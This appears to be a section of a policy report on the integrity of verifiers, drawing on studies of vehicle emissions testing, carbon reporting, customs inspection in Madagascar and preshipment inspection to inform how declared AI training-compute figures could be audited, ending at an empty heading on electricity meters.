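Vehicle testing provides evidence on what happens when verifiers compete for customers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could attract drivers by making the test easier to pass but not by charging less.

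A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver went elsewhere, the garage lost more than the test fee, because most testing garages also do repairs, and servicing a single car can bring in over $2,000 a year. This future repair work acts as a side payment, though the driver and the mechanic may never discuss it. Inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and undercover operations elsewhere had found few bribes to individual inspectors. A regulator who fixes the verifier's fee therefore still needs to find out what else the verifier sells.

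Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so Bennett and colleagues equate this to roughly one more pass for every 100 cars that should fail. Nearby competitors had no such effect on garages that tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.

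The effect was also larger for cars that were easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this resets the car's self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed cars built before 2001 to pass with two incomplete self-checks and newer cars with only one. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the older group, which would be hard to explain if the only difference were that busy neighbourhoods had cleaner cars.

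Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### One station or two in Chile

Adding one more garage in New York has a tiny effect. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that this is because New York garages already had plenty of competitors. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test vehicles in each local market, and about half the markets had only one company. They used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, and followed the same vehicles and companies over time as rivals entered 13 markets.

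When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing the whole inspection at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations rejected only half as many polluting cars. The change was largest where there had been a single company, and additional competitors had less effect. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect.

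Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new station opened. Companies knew roughly a year ahead that a rival was coming, and may have been building a reputation for easy passes while they still had no local competitor.

Chile comes closer than Gujarat to separating choice from payment. Drivers pay for the test before and after a rival station enters, and the main change is that they can now go elsewhere. But the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles had grown, rather than choosing the 13 markets at random. No one backchecked the cars either, so the pass rate could have risen partly because sole stations had been failing sound cars. Barahona and colleagues answer this with data showing that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 per cent after entry. That supports their explanation, although the effect is surprisingly large for one change in vehicle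 testing.

They propose one operator per market, chosen by competitive tender. Companies would compete on price to win the contract but not on leniency afterwards. A city that wants several stations could assign each driver to one and tax switching. Drivers would still pay under either arrangement.

### Carbon reports in China

Verification can also fail when the government pays for it. In China's national carbon market, power companies report their emissions and provincial governments organise the verification, often by hiring private firms. In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicised cases against four companies that did consulting, testing or verification for the market. It accused one of helping power companies falsify coal samples and test reports, and criticised others for verification so superficial that their reports were wrong. The rules assigned a deliberately high carbon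 content to coal that a company hadn't tested, so a laboratory result showing less carbon was worth money.

When provinces paid the verifiers, the verifiers no longer depended on fees from the power companies, but the change gave nobody a reason to do thorough work. Some verifiers are carbon consultancies that also sell advice to companies in the market, so they can still lose business by being strict.

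Earlier evidence from China's pilot carbon markets was more reassuring. *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared companies' own figures with the verified ones in Beijing and Hubei, and found that the gap narrowed over time in Beijing. Companies may have learned to measure better, but the gap would also narrow if verifiers became more willing to accept what companies told them. Only an independent third measurement, like the backchecks in Gujarat, could distinguish between these explanations.

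### What a good reputation is worth

Defenders of private verification argue that a verifier has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain from any one client. If a verifier with 100 clients lies for one of them, it risks losing the other 99. On this view, a regulator needn't interfere with who pays, because the reports of a verifier that lies for money will soon be worthless.

Reputation keeps a verifier honest only if someone discovers its lies and the people who choose the verifier care about them. A government that hires an inspection firm to protect its revenue wants an accurate one, at least in principle. A factory over the pollution limit wants a lenient auditor, so the auditor protects its reputation with such clients by being lenient. Reputation can still work when declarants choose the verifier, if the authority relying on the reports is suspicious of those from careless firms.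 Honest declarants will then pay more for a firm that the authority trusts.

Duflo and colleagues mention a companion study in which they found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. But according to the 2012 draft, many of the auditors that the regulator considered most reputable had still cut back their audit work or given it up for consulting.

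Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, but they also cite the American credit-rating agencies as a warning. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. By mid-2009, 80 per cent of the complex bundles of debt that Standard & Poor's had given its top rating in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade. Honest misjudgement of the housing market could explain much of that. But Griffin and Tang found that accuracy also varied within a single firm, as it had in Gujarat. One agency's internal monitoring team judged these bundles more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, which is harder to explain as honest misjudgement.

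Competition doesn't necessarily help either. Becker and Milbourn, whom Bennett and colleagues cite, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

### The cost of paying centrally

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant, including plants' spending on pollution-control equipment, and benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative because they rest on rough estimates of the harm from pollution and leave out some of the plants' costs.

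The researchers raised the money for the experiment. A permanent scheme would have to use taxes or charge the plants. Charging the plants needn't bring back the old problem if each plant owes the same amount whatever the auditor reports and can't withhold payment.

A flat fee is simple, but it doesn't vary with the work required. The 2012 draft estimates that a thorough audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees, depending on the plant. At a fee of 45,000, every audit in that range was profitable. At 30,000, auditors would lose money on thorough audits of textile plants and be tempted to skip tests there. Paying by the size of the job avoids this, but someone then has to judge the size, and both the auditor and the plant may want to influence that judgement.

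Assigning a different verifier each time also loses what the previous one learned about the client. This matters little for sampling chimney gas, but Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor to a company's accounts for more than a year, because learning the books takes time. An AI developer's computing records would probably take time to learn too.

Drivers in Chile would also lose some convenience if they had only one inspection company to go to. Inspections took 26 per cent less time after a competitor arrived, although some of that may have been because inspectors were less careful. Even if the whole reduction came from better service, Barahona and colleagues estimate that a monopoly would cost each driver only about $3 in extra time.

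A less visible drawback of central payment is that it concentrates power. Whoever runs the lottery and the pool can favour particular auditors, and a plant that can no longer bribe its auditor with future work may try to bribe the official who makes the assignments. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results might weaken after two years if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

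### What India did next

Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the experiment. The approved version included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The state also began paying for all these audits centrally, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Nobody appears to have published data on whether auditors stayed honest once the reform became permanent, which would be the most useful follow-up to the experiment.

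India's national government has since created its own system under the Environment Audit Rules, which came into force on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, but according to Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, they leave the assignment method and the fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for a central pool so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. If the guidelines instead let companies negotiate fees with their assigned auditors, an auditor could still earn more by promising a favourable report.

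## Do random assignment, a second inspector and better information help?

India's new rules don't settle who will run the lottery that assigns auditors, and that choice can matter a lot. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, a computer system was supposed to assign customs inspectors at random, but the staff who controlled it apparently took bribes to give importers' agents the inspectors they wanted.

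*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) uses the port's import records from 2015 to 2018. The verifiers were customs inspectors rather than hired firms, and the relying authority was the government, which raised about half of its tax revenue through customs. Nearly all importers filed their declarations through brokers, licensed agents who handled the paperwork. The port had about 16 inspectors, and in a typical half-year 46 brokers filed an average of 173 declarations each. Many brokers had worked for customs or recruited people who had, and they often socialised with the inspectors.

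Good pay did not keep the inspectors honest. They earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times Madagascar's income per person, plus 5 to 20 per cent of the fines they imposed. But only 6 per cent of inspectors in a national survey thought that customs punished unethical conduct, so they had little reason to fear losing their jobs. Their share of the fines was also smaller than the bribes importers could afford to offer. An inspector who finds $10,000 in unpaid duty and adds a $10,000 fine earns at most $2,000, while the importer saves $20,000 if the inspector reports nothing.

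### Pairings too frequent to be random

Under the official rules, each new declaration goes to whichever inspector is logged in and has the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors therefore get more declarations than slow ones, but nobody should get an unusually large share of one broker's. Chalendard and colleagues measure the excess for each inspector and broker in each half-year:

excess share = inspector's share of that broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

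Suppose an inspector handles one-sixteenth of the port's declarations. If they are assigned at random, she should get about 11 of a broker's 173, and the chance of her getting 20 or more is below 1 per cent. If she gets 52, she has 30 per cent of the broker's declarations instead of about 6, an excess of 24 percentage points.

An inspector's normal share is an estimate, so the researchers drew 1,000 plausible sets of shares and simulated 10,000 random assignments for each. They called a pairing excessive only if its actual number of declarations was higher than in 99 per cent of the simulations, for at least 99 per cent of the sets. Between January 2015 and November 2017, 10.3 per cent of declarations came from excessive pairings.

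Some repeated pairings might have an innocent cause. For example, a broker who files mostly on Mondays could keep meeting an inspector who works mostly on Mondays. The researchers therefore estimated 116 statistical models, one for each inspector in each half-year, controlling for the day of the week, the type of goods and the risk of the shipment. With these controls, the estimated share of affected declarations was 10.1 per cent, almost the same as before.

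Luck could also produce a few false alarms. The 16 inspectors and 46 brokers make 736 possible pairs, and a simple 1 per cent test would flag about seven of them by chance. Chalendard and colleagues therefore applied their method to two groups of declarations where a broker would gain little by choosing the inspector. One group was exempt from tax, and the other came from trusted importers whose goods inspectors didn't check. The share of excessive pairings was zero in the first group and 1 per cent in the second.

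The method needs many assignments. An AI developer might declare only three large training runs in a year. If a fair lottery chose among five audit firms, the developer would have a 1 in 25 chance of getting the same firm all three times, so even that result would be weak evidence of tampering.

Most of the manipulation at Toamasina seems to have happened in the IT department. The port manager could also reassign declarations, for example when an inspector was ill. He reassigned only 6 per cent, but his changes made the pattern stronger. An outside auditor noticed someone using the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally needed only a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. One inspector complained of never getting "the good declarations".

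### What the chosen inspectors did

An unusual pairing doesn't prove collusion, so Chalendard and colleagues looked at what the declarations contained and how inspectors handled them. About half of the declarations in excessive pairings had a potential tax yield above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others. The declarations in excessive pairings also had higher risk scores and lower declared prices relative to similar goods.

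A rise of 10 percentage points in the excess share went with clearance that was about 20 per cent faster, or roughly four hours, and with a 2.8 per cent lower likelihood that the inspector recorded fraud, whereas an honest inspector would examine such declarations more closely. These estimates compare how the same inspector treats different brokers. Brokers merely seeking out lazy inspectors would therefore not explain the pattern, because those inspectors should have been just as quick with everyone else's declarations.

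The researchers estimate that the average affected declaration would have brought in 26 per cent more tax without the excessive pairing, and that the port's total tax revenue would have been 3 per cent higher. They describe these as back-of-the-envelope figures. In any half-year, the two most corrupt inspectors accounted for 55 per cent of the losses.

Nobody observed the bribes, and the 3 per cent covers only this one scheme. A broker whose inspector is assigned at random can still offer a bribe afterwards, and the method won't detect it. If every inspector took bribes on the same terms, no broker would pay to choose one, so the assignments would look random even though the whole port was corrupt. Random assignment therefore helps most when some inspectors are honest, because a broker who plans to cheat then risks being assigned one.

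### Moving the lottery outside customs

After seeing an early version of these results, the customs service punished several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017, it handed assignment to GasyNet, a public-private partnership that already analysed risks for customs. GasyNet ran the lottery on its own software, and the excessive pairings almost disappeared. This supports the original diagnosis, since pairings caused by inspectors' working hours would have continued.

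The excessive pairings returned a few months later. Customs IT staff had apparently found that they could temporarily switch off the function that sent new declarations to GasyNet. Declarations filed during those intervals never entered the lottery. Staff withheld 7.2 per cent of declarations this way, and the new excessive pairings occurred only among these. The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired too often with the same brokers before the reform, which suggests that the old partnerships had survived.

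Some innocent declarations also missed the lottery because their brokers happened to file them while the function was off. Inspectors gave these declarations no special treatment, and favoured a declaration withheld from the lottery only when it came from a broker with whom they were paired excessively often.

GasyNet could identify the withheld declarations by comparing those it had assigned each day with those customs had cleared. Even a fair lottery can fail if someone else decides which declarations enter it, so whoever runs it needs an independent count of the declarations that should enter. Undeclared training runs pose a similar problem, because checking the declared runs will not reveal them. Philippine importers created a similar problem when they moved to duty-free zones after splitting shipments became harder.

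### Why the most corrupt inspectors looked productive

The most corrupt inspectors at Toamasina collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, even though they also lost more tax. They manipulated assignment to get the most valuable declarations. An invented example shows how this works.

| Average per declaration | Honest inspector | Colluding inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax due | $8,000 | $20,000 |
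| Tax collected | $7,600 | $14,000 |
| Tax lost | $400 | $6,000 |

A manager who ranks these two by tax collected will reward the wrong one. Customs offered bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter to inspectors who did best on clearance speed, fraud detection and revenue. A colluding inspector could do well on speed and revenue without trying to game the bonus scheme.

With a working lottery, the manager's ranking would be much fairer, because all inspectors would receive a similar mix of declarations. Once someone rigs it, the manager has to compare tax collected with tax due, which is harder to measure. Chalendard and colleagues estimated the tax due by multiplying the weight of the goods by a reference price and the tax rate. Their main reference price was the median that other importers in Madagascar had declared for the same product from the same country. This probably understates the losses,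 since many of those importers were cheating too.

### Two inspectors who check each other

Governments rarely assigned inspection firms at random. Dequiedt and colleagues reproduce the inspection industry's list of 30 government programmes in January 2009, of which 25 were monopolies. Bangladesh divided the work by geography, Nigeria by port of arrival and Ghana by means of transport. In Angola importers could choose the firm, and in Uzbekistan importers or exporters could. Nigerian importers could also switch firms by changing ports.

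A government can make its choice of verifier matter less by having a second one report on the same goods. In Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi (2012), *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs*, the government can use both a private inspection firm and its own customs service to check an importer's declaration. Under the best contract in the model, the firm and customs supervise each other, which helps give everyone, including the importer, a reason to be honest.

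The earlier maize example shows the basic idea, though its figures are not from their model. Hiding 1,500 tonnes saves the importer $30,000. If someone exposes the lie, the importer loses $90,000 and a customs officer who helped loses $120,000. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the two expect to lose $10,500 between them. That is less than the $30,000 saved, so they can strike a deal.

Now suppose an honest firm weighs the maize before it leaves port and reports directly to the finance ministry. If the ministry compares the firm's figure with the customs figure on a random quarter of cargoes, the importer and the officer expect to lose at least $52,500, and the deal no longer pays. The comparison also protects the government if the importer bribes the firm instead, because an honest officer who finds the missing maize will contradict the firm's report.

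The ministry can also reward whichever verifier is right when the two reports differ. If the reward is $15,000, an importer who wants both to lie has to offer each at least that much to forgo the chance of exposing the other. The two bribes then use up the whole $30,000, even if nobody else checks. With only one verifier, the reward would have to be $30,000. When both are honest, the reports agree and the ministry pays nothing. The penalty for being wrong has to be larger than the reward, or the firm and the officer could stage a disagreement and share the difference.

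### Who should see the first report?

The firm inspects cargo before shipment and customs inspects it after arrival, so the ministry has to decide whether customs should see the firm's report. Dequiedt and colleagues point out that two common reasons for hiring a firm lead to opposite answers. If customs officers are honest but poorly informed, they should see the report before deciding which cargoes to open, because it helps them focus on suspicious ones. If the firm was hired to police the officers, they must not see it. An officer who sees that the firm reported 10,000 tonnes will know not to certify 8,500, and one who sees that the firm missed the extra maize will know that it is safe to lie.

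Actual programmes generally gave customs the report. *Use of Internal Information, External Information Acquisition and Customs Underreporting* (Chalendard 2015) describes the procedure in an unnamed African country. The importer files the invoice, the cargo receipt and the firm's report with customs, and so has a strong reason to declare the same figures as the report.

His results suggest that this works at least partly as intended. When the firm inspected one percentage point more of a product's shipments, the gap between the exporting country's statistics and the importing country's was 0.7 per cent smaller. The effect roughly doubled when he tried to correct for the firm not inspecting shipments at random. For this correction he used the share of each product that passed through the main customs office, which handles many of the goods the firm is likely to inspect. The method fails if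 goods at that office are easier or harder to undervalue for some other reason.

Chalendard also found that importers understated less when customs had seen more declarations of the same product from the same country. Each 1 per cent increase in past declarations was associated with a gap about 0.4 per cent smaller. Officers apparently remember what similar goods cost, although he knew of no customs service in Sub-Saharan Africa that systematically compared new declarations with old ones. Unlike the firm's report, these records cost the government almost nothing extra to collect.

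If a government wants the firm's report both to inform customs officers and to police them, it could make the officers record their own findings before they open the report. ISO recommends a similar rule for surveyors who weigh a ship at discharge. Customs would still have the firm's figures before setting the duty, but couldn't use them to choose which cargoes to inspect.

### When customs and the firm disagree

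Comparing the two reports is called reconciliation. Most contracts with inspection firms provide for it, but Dequiedt and colleagues report that few countries do it. The firm and customs often have no data link, and goods covered by one certificate may arrive in several consignments, each with its own declaration. Mauritania was one of the few countries that did compare the reports, and it did so in the finance minister's office.

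Even where governments reconciled the reports, they did so only periodically, and the responsible ministry often ignored the results. Delay makes disagreements harder to settle. A ministry that learns on the day of arrival that two weights differ can send someone to weigh the maize again. Six months later, people have eaten the maize, and the ministry can no longer find out who was wrong.

Dequiedt and colleagues recommend that the contract set out the procedure, require the ministry to make regular comparisons, and specify the action to be taken against whichever side is at fault. Because the inspection firm usually earns a percentage of the value it certifies, they suggest that a firm caught overstating a value should repay the excess fee and pay a fine. This penalty is a more credible threat than cancelling the contract, since a ministry can impose it for a single bad report without finding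 a new firm.

### When both join the deal

A second inspector is much less useful if the importer can bribe both. If the firm and the officer each certify 8,500 tonnes of maize, their reports agree and reconciling them reveals nothing. If the firm's penalty is also $120,000, the three of them have $330,000 to lose. But at a 5 per cent chance of exposure they expect to lose only $16,500, less than the $30,000 saved by lying. Without rewards, the government still has to expose more than 9.1 per cent of such lies to deter them, compared with 14.3 per cent when customs works alone, so the second inspector reduces the need for backchecks but doesn't remove it.

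The reward for exposing the other verifier makes a joint deal harder only while the two don't trust each other. Regular dealings build trust, which is a good reason to minimize contact between the firm and customs, as Dequiedt and colleagues recommend.

They particularly object to hiring one firm both to inspect imports and to help modernise customs. Modernising customs requires the firm to work closely with the people it is checking, and legitimate cooperation can soon turn into collusion. The firm also has little reason to modernise customs well, since success would end its inspection work.

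Who signs the contract matters for the same reason. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, customs itself signed the contract with the inspection firm. In Mali, the national employers' federation signed one for 2007–2010, so importers' representatives had hired the firm that would check importers. Dequiedt and colleagues think the finance ministry should normally sign, since it ranks above customs and wants the revenue.

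They also defend percentage fees. A firm that earns a share of the value it certifies wants high values, while a corrupt customs officer wants low ones, so the two find it harder to agree on a false figure. A fairer flat fee might therefore increase collusion. The argument is sound in principle, but the effect is probably weak, because the fee the firm loses by certifying a low value is so small compared with the duty saved that the importer can easily compensate the firm.

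All of this advice assumes that the government wants honest reports. If corruption reaches the ministry, Dequiedt and colleagues see no point in using inspection programmes to improve governance. If customs is extremely corrupt but the ministry is not, they would reform customs first, or even hand its management to a private company for a time, as Mozambique did in 1996 and Angola in 2001. The government could hire an inspection firm once it was able to supervise one.

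### Giving inspectors better information

An inspector may also pass a false declaration because they can't tell it is false, particularly when the false part is a price. In Madagascar's records, 67 per cent of detected customs fraud was undervaluation, which weighing the goods can't reveal.

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) studied two attempts to help Madagascar's customs inspectors. In the first, GasyNet sent inspectors valuation advice, a detailed report on what each item in a shipment should cost, but only for a small number of high-risk declarations. Comparing these declarations with the others would therefore mostly show that suspicious declarations contain more fraud.

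The researchers instead used changes in the supply of advice. Declarations with the same risk score were more likely to receive advice in some ports and periods than in others, so the researchers compared how inspectors treated them across those ports and periods. This works only if nothing that changed the supply of advice, such as a lighter workload, also affected inspectors directly. The results didn't change when the researchers adjusted for workload, and the supply of advice didn't predict how inspectors treated declarations that received none.

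The second attempt was a randomised trial that ran for 14 weeks between October 2018 and February 2019. Customs' own risk unit wrote detailed comments on a random selection of high-risk declarations. Another random selection carried a tag stating that the performance unit, which reports to the head of customs, would review how the inspector handled the declaration, but giving no information about the goods.

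| | Fraud findings | Tax collected | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation advice | +21.7 points | +5.2 points | More scanning, slower clearance |
| Detailed comments | +3.1 points | +1 point | More scanning, slower clearance |
| Monitoring tag | No clear change | No clear change | More scanning |

The results for comments apply to declarations that hadn't already received valuation advice. Comments added little for those that had, though there were too few to be sure.

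Specific information seems to have mattered most. Only comments that contained figures, such as prices, or referred to earlier shipments were associated with significant improvements. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the risk unit chose which comments would contain figures. But if specific information did matter most, that would explain why GasyNet's more detailed reports had a much larger effect. The comments were also cheap because the risk unit wrote them without hiring anyone.

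### What inspectors did with the information

The gain from valuation advice was small compared with the fraud that remained. Importers declared values that were on average 37 per cent below GasyNet's reference value. GasyNet's figures must contain some errors, but Chalendard and colleagues doubt that these could explain such a large gap. On goods worth $100,000 with a 20 per cent duty, an importer who declares $63,000 avoids $7,400. If the 5.2-point gain means 5.2 per cent of the duty first declared, the advice recovers about $655, or roughly a tenth of the duty avoided.

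The effect was also smallest for high-stakes declarations, which the researchers defined as those with potential tax above $10,000. Inspectors who received valuation advice on these were less likely to report fraud, added less tax and cleared the goods faster than when they handled smaller declarations with similar undervaluation. The detailed comments also had a smaller effect on tax for high-stakes declarations.

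Faster clearance fits collusion better than honest disputes over prices, because a bribe is worth more when more tax is at stake. Large importers might have better lawyers or more convincing invoices, which could make it harder for an honest inspector to prove that their prices were false, but such disputes should slow clearance down.

The Toamasina assignment records support this explanation. They cover most of the period in which Chalendard and colleagues studied valuation advice, and declarations in excessive pairings were more likely than others to receive this advice. So GasyNet was sending some of its reports to inspectors whom the broker had chosen in advance. The same advice might have raised more tax if a working lottery had sent the declarations to honest inspectors.

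Monitoring may still be useful despite the results of the monitoring tags. The trial followed a period of strikes and coincided with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new managers who wouldn't follow up on the old ones' reviews. Few inspectors believed that customs punished misconduct. The tags led them to scan more goods, which a reviewer can easily count, but not to collect more tax. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors faced a second measurement of the same chimney and could lose money if their own was wrong.

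### Verifiers who cannot see and verifiers who will not report

An inspector catches a false declaration only by both discovering the truth and reporting it. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives the share of false declarations that the inspector reports:

| | Reports 90% of what they find | Reports 20% of what they find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovers half of false declarations | 45% | 10% |
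| Discovers 80% of false declarations | 72% | 16% |

In this invented example, better information adds 27 percentage points for a mostly honest inspector but only 6 for a mostly dishonest one. Better incentives also help more when the inspector is well informed. A government whose inspectors are both poorly informed and dishonest has to fix both problems. If it tries one remedy at a time, it may conclude too early that neither works.

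Information can also change incentives. Chalendard and colleagues note that inspectors knew their superiors could see GasyNet's advice and the risk unit's comments. An inspector who accepts a price of $63,000 can normally say that it looked reasonable, but that excuse is much weaker if a report in the file puts the value at $100,000. Some of the extra fraud findings may therefore have come from inspectors who already knew the truth and now felt they had to report it. The monitoring tags partly separate the effect of incentives from that of information, because they warned inspectors of a review without telling them anything about the goods. However, a review is also less threatening when the reviewer has no figure to compare with the inspector's.

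An authority can use this difference to find out whether a verifier lacks information or is knowingly passing false figures, which a backcheck alone can't show. If the authority gives the verifier accurate information on a random sample of cases and the reports improve, ignorance was probably part of the problem. If the verifier still passes false figures after seeing the correct ones, more information won't help. For training compute, an auditor who can't see the cluster's records lacks information, while one who has read them may still pass false figures to keep next year's contract.

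Dequiedt and colleagues warn that technical improvements such as computerisation may simply help corrupt customs officers to be corrupt more efficiently. At Toamasina, the assignment software gave brokers a convenient way to reach the right inspector before the goods arrived. Detailed information can also strengthen an inspector's threats against an importer. After the trial in Madagascar, some businesses complained that a few inspectors had used it as an excuse to delay goods and demand more bribes. Interviews suggested that this was not widespread, but the researchers could not measure extortion.

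## How can a declared training-compute figure be tested?

An auditor has to calculate total training compute from the developer's records and compare it with the declared figure. There are two standard methods, one starting from the chips used in training and the other from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on.

### Counting from the chips

The European Commission gives the hardware formula as:

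C = N × L × H × U

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is one chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is the utilisation. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 8,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so:

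8,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed, but this depends on the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations in both formats equally. An auditor who assumes the wrong format could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

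Utilisation is harder to establish. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training. Across that range, the example run could have used between 0.82 × 10^25 and 2.46 × 10^25 FLOP, so someone who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation couldn't tell which side of the threshold the run was on.

### Counting from the model

The second method needs no information about the chips. It uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the approximation is:

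C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. If a developer uses the same text several times, each use counts. Suppose the model in the example has 180 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains where the 6 comes from. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, chip makers also usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations when they state peak speeds, so the two methods use the same unit. A developer who counted each pair as one operation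 would report half the total.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *P* includes only the active parameters, and an auditor who counted every parameter would overstate the compute. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with text length, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

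### How far honest estimates can differ

The two estimates for the example run are about 1 per cent apart, which is unusually close. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 published estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Given that spread, some pairs probably differ by more than the factor of 2 that Erben and colleagues state as the maximum. By comparison, a surveyor's estimate of the weight of a ship's cargo is usually accurate to within about 1 per cent.

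Now suppose the developer declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the run below the threshold. An auditor calculates 1.62 × 10^25 from the parameter and token counts, 1.8 times the declared figure. Two honest people using different methods could differ by this much. The gap is larger than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows, but that limit applies to the developer's best judgement, and the auditor's estimate could be wrong. The auditor has good reason to ask for more records but not enough evidence to allege fraud.

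An assumed utilisation can produce much larger errors. In one of the Commission's examples, the published description of a language model with 1 billion parameters reports 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter formula would give the same figure only if the model had trained on roughly 100 trillion tokens, about three times the most the Commission lists for any other model. The real utilisation was probably far below 50 per cent, or else the chips spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

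Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that the authority use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.62 × 10^25, the mean is 1.21 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission instead lets developers choose their method. A developer whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer the lower one.

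### Five checks on the declared figure

Erben and colleagues discuss five ways to test a declaration that don't require new hardware:

| Check | Data needed | Who supplies them | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between methods | Chips, time, utilisation, parameters, tokens | The developer | Mistakes and inconsistent lies |
| Energy use | Electricity used during training | The developer, or whoever runs the meter | Roughly how many chips ran, and for how long |
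| Cloud records | Chips rented, hours, network activity | The cloud company | An upper limit on the run |
| Model performance | Test scores | Anyone who can use the model | A model that is surprisingly good for its declared compute |
| Whistleblowers | Documents and testimony | Staff of the developer or cloud company | Whether someone knew the figure was false |

### When every figure comes from the developer

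Comparing the two methods is the easiest check, since the developer already has the data. But Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance only if it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. In the example, the developer would have to declare less than about 0.16 × 10^25 FLOP to create such a gap.

The more serious weakness is that all the figures come from the developer, who can choose a false total and make every input fit it, so that the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't detect fraudulent reporting. Similarly, if an importer and a colluding surveyor both falsely report 9,900 tonnes, customs can't detect the fraud by comparing their reports. Asking for more figures makes a consistent lie harder to construct, but doesn't rule one out.

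Even when the developer is honest, agreement between the two methods may be weak evidence for the declared figure, because engineers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second. In the example, 15 trillion tokens in 60 days is about 2.9 million a second. At 6 × 180 billion operations per token, the cluster performs about 3.13 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 39.5 per cent of its theoretical peak. If the developer rounded this to 40 per cent and put it into the hardware formula, the result would match the parameter method's total, apart from rounding, because both would depend on the same token count. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the utilisation figure comes from the chips' activity logs or from the token count.

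An auditor can test some inputs directly. With access to the finished model, they can count its parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because the model contains no simple record of it, so the auditor needs the data and the training logs.

Erben and colleagues note that logs for each chip are also unwieldy to submit, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for the whole cluster. This would save a lot of work, but an average is much easier to invent than thousands of consistent logs. A developer could submit the averages but keep the logs, so that an auditor could examine a random sample.

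The authority can also compare developers with one another. If most report about 40 per cent utilisation on a certain type of chip and one reports 22 per cent, the authority can ask why. That developer's engineers may simply be less experienced.

Another option is to collect some figures before training. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the authority once they have committed the computing resources, and report again after training. The first notice would include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the planned duration. A developer who already intends to lie can file a false plan, but will have to explain any later changes to it.

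### Reading the electricity meter

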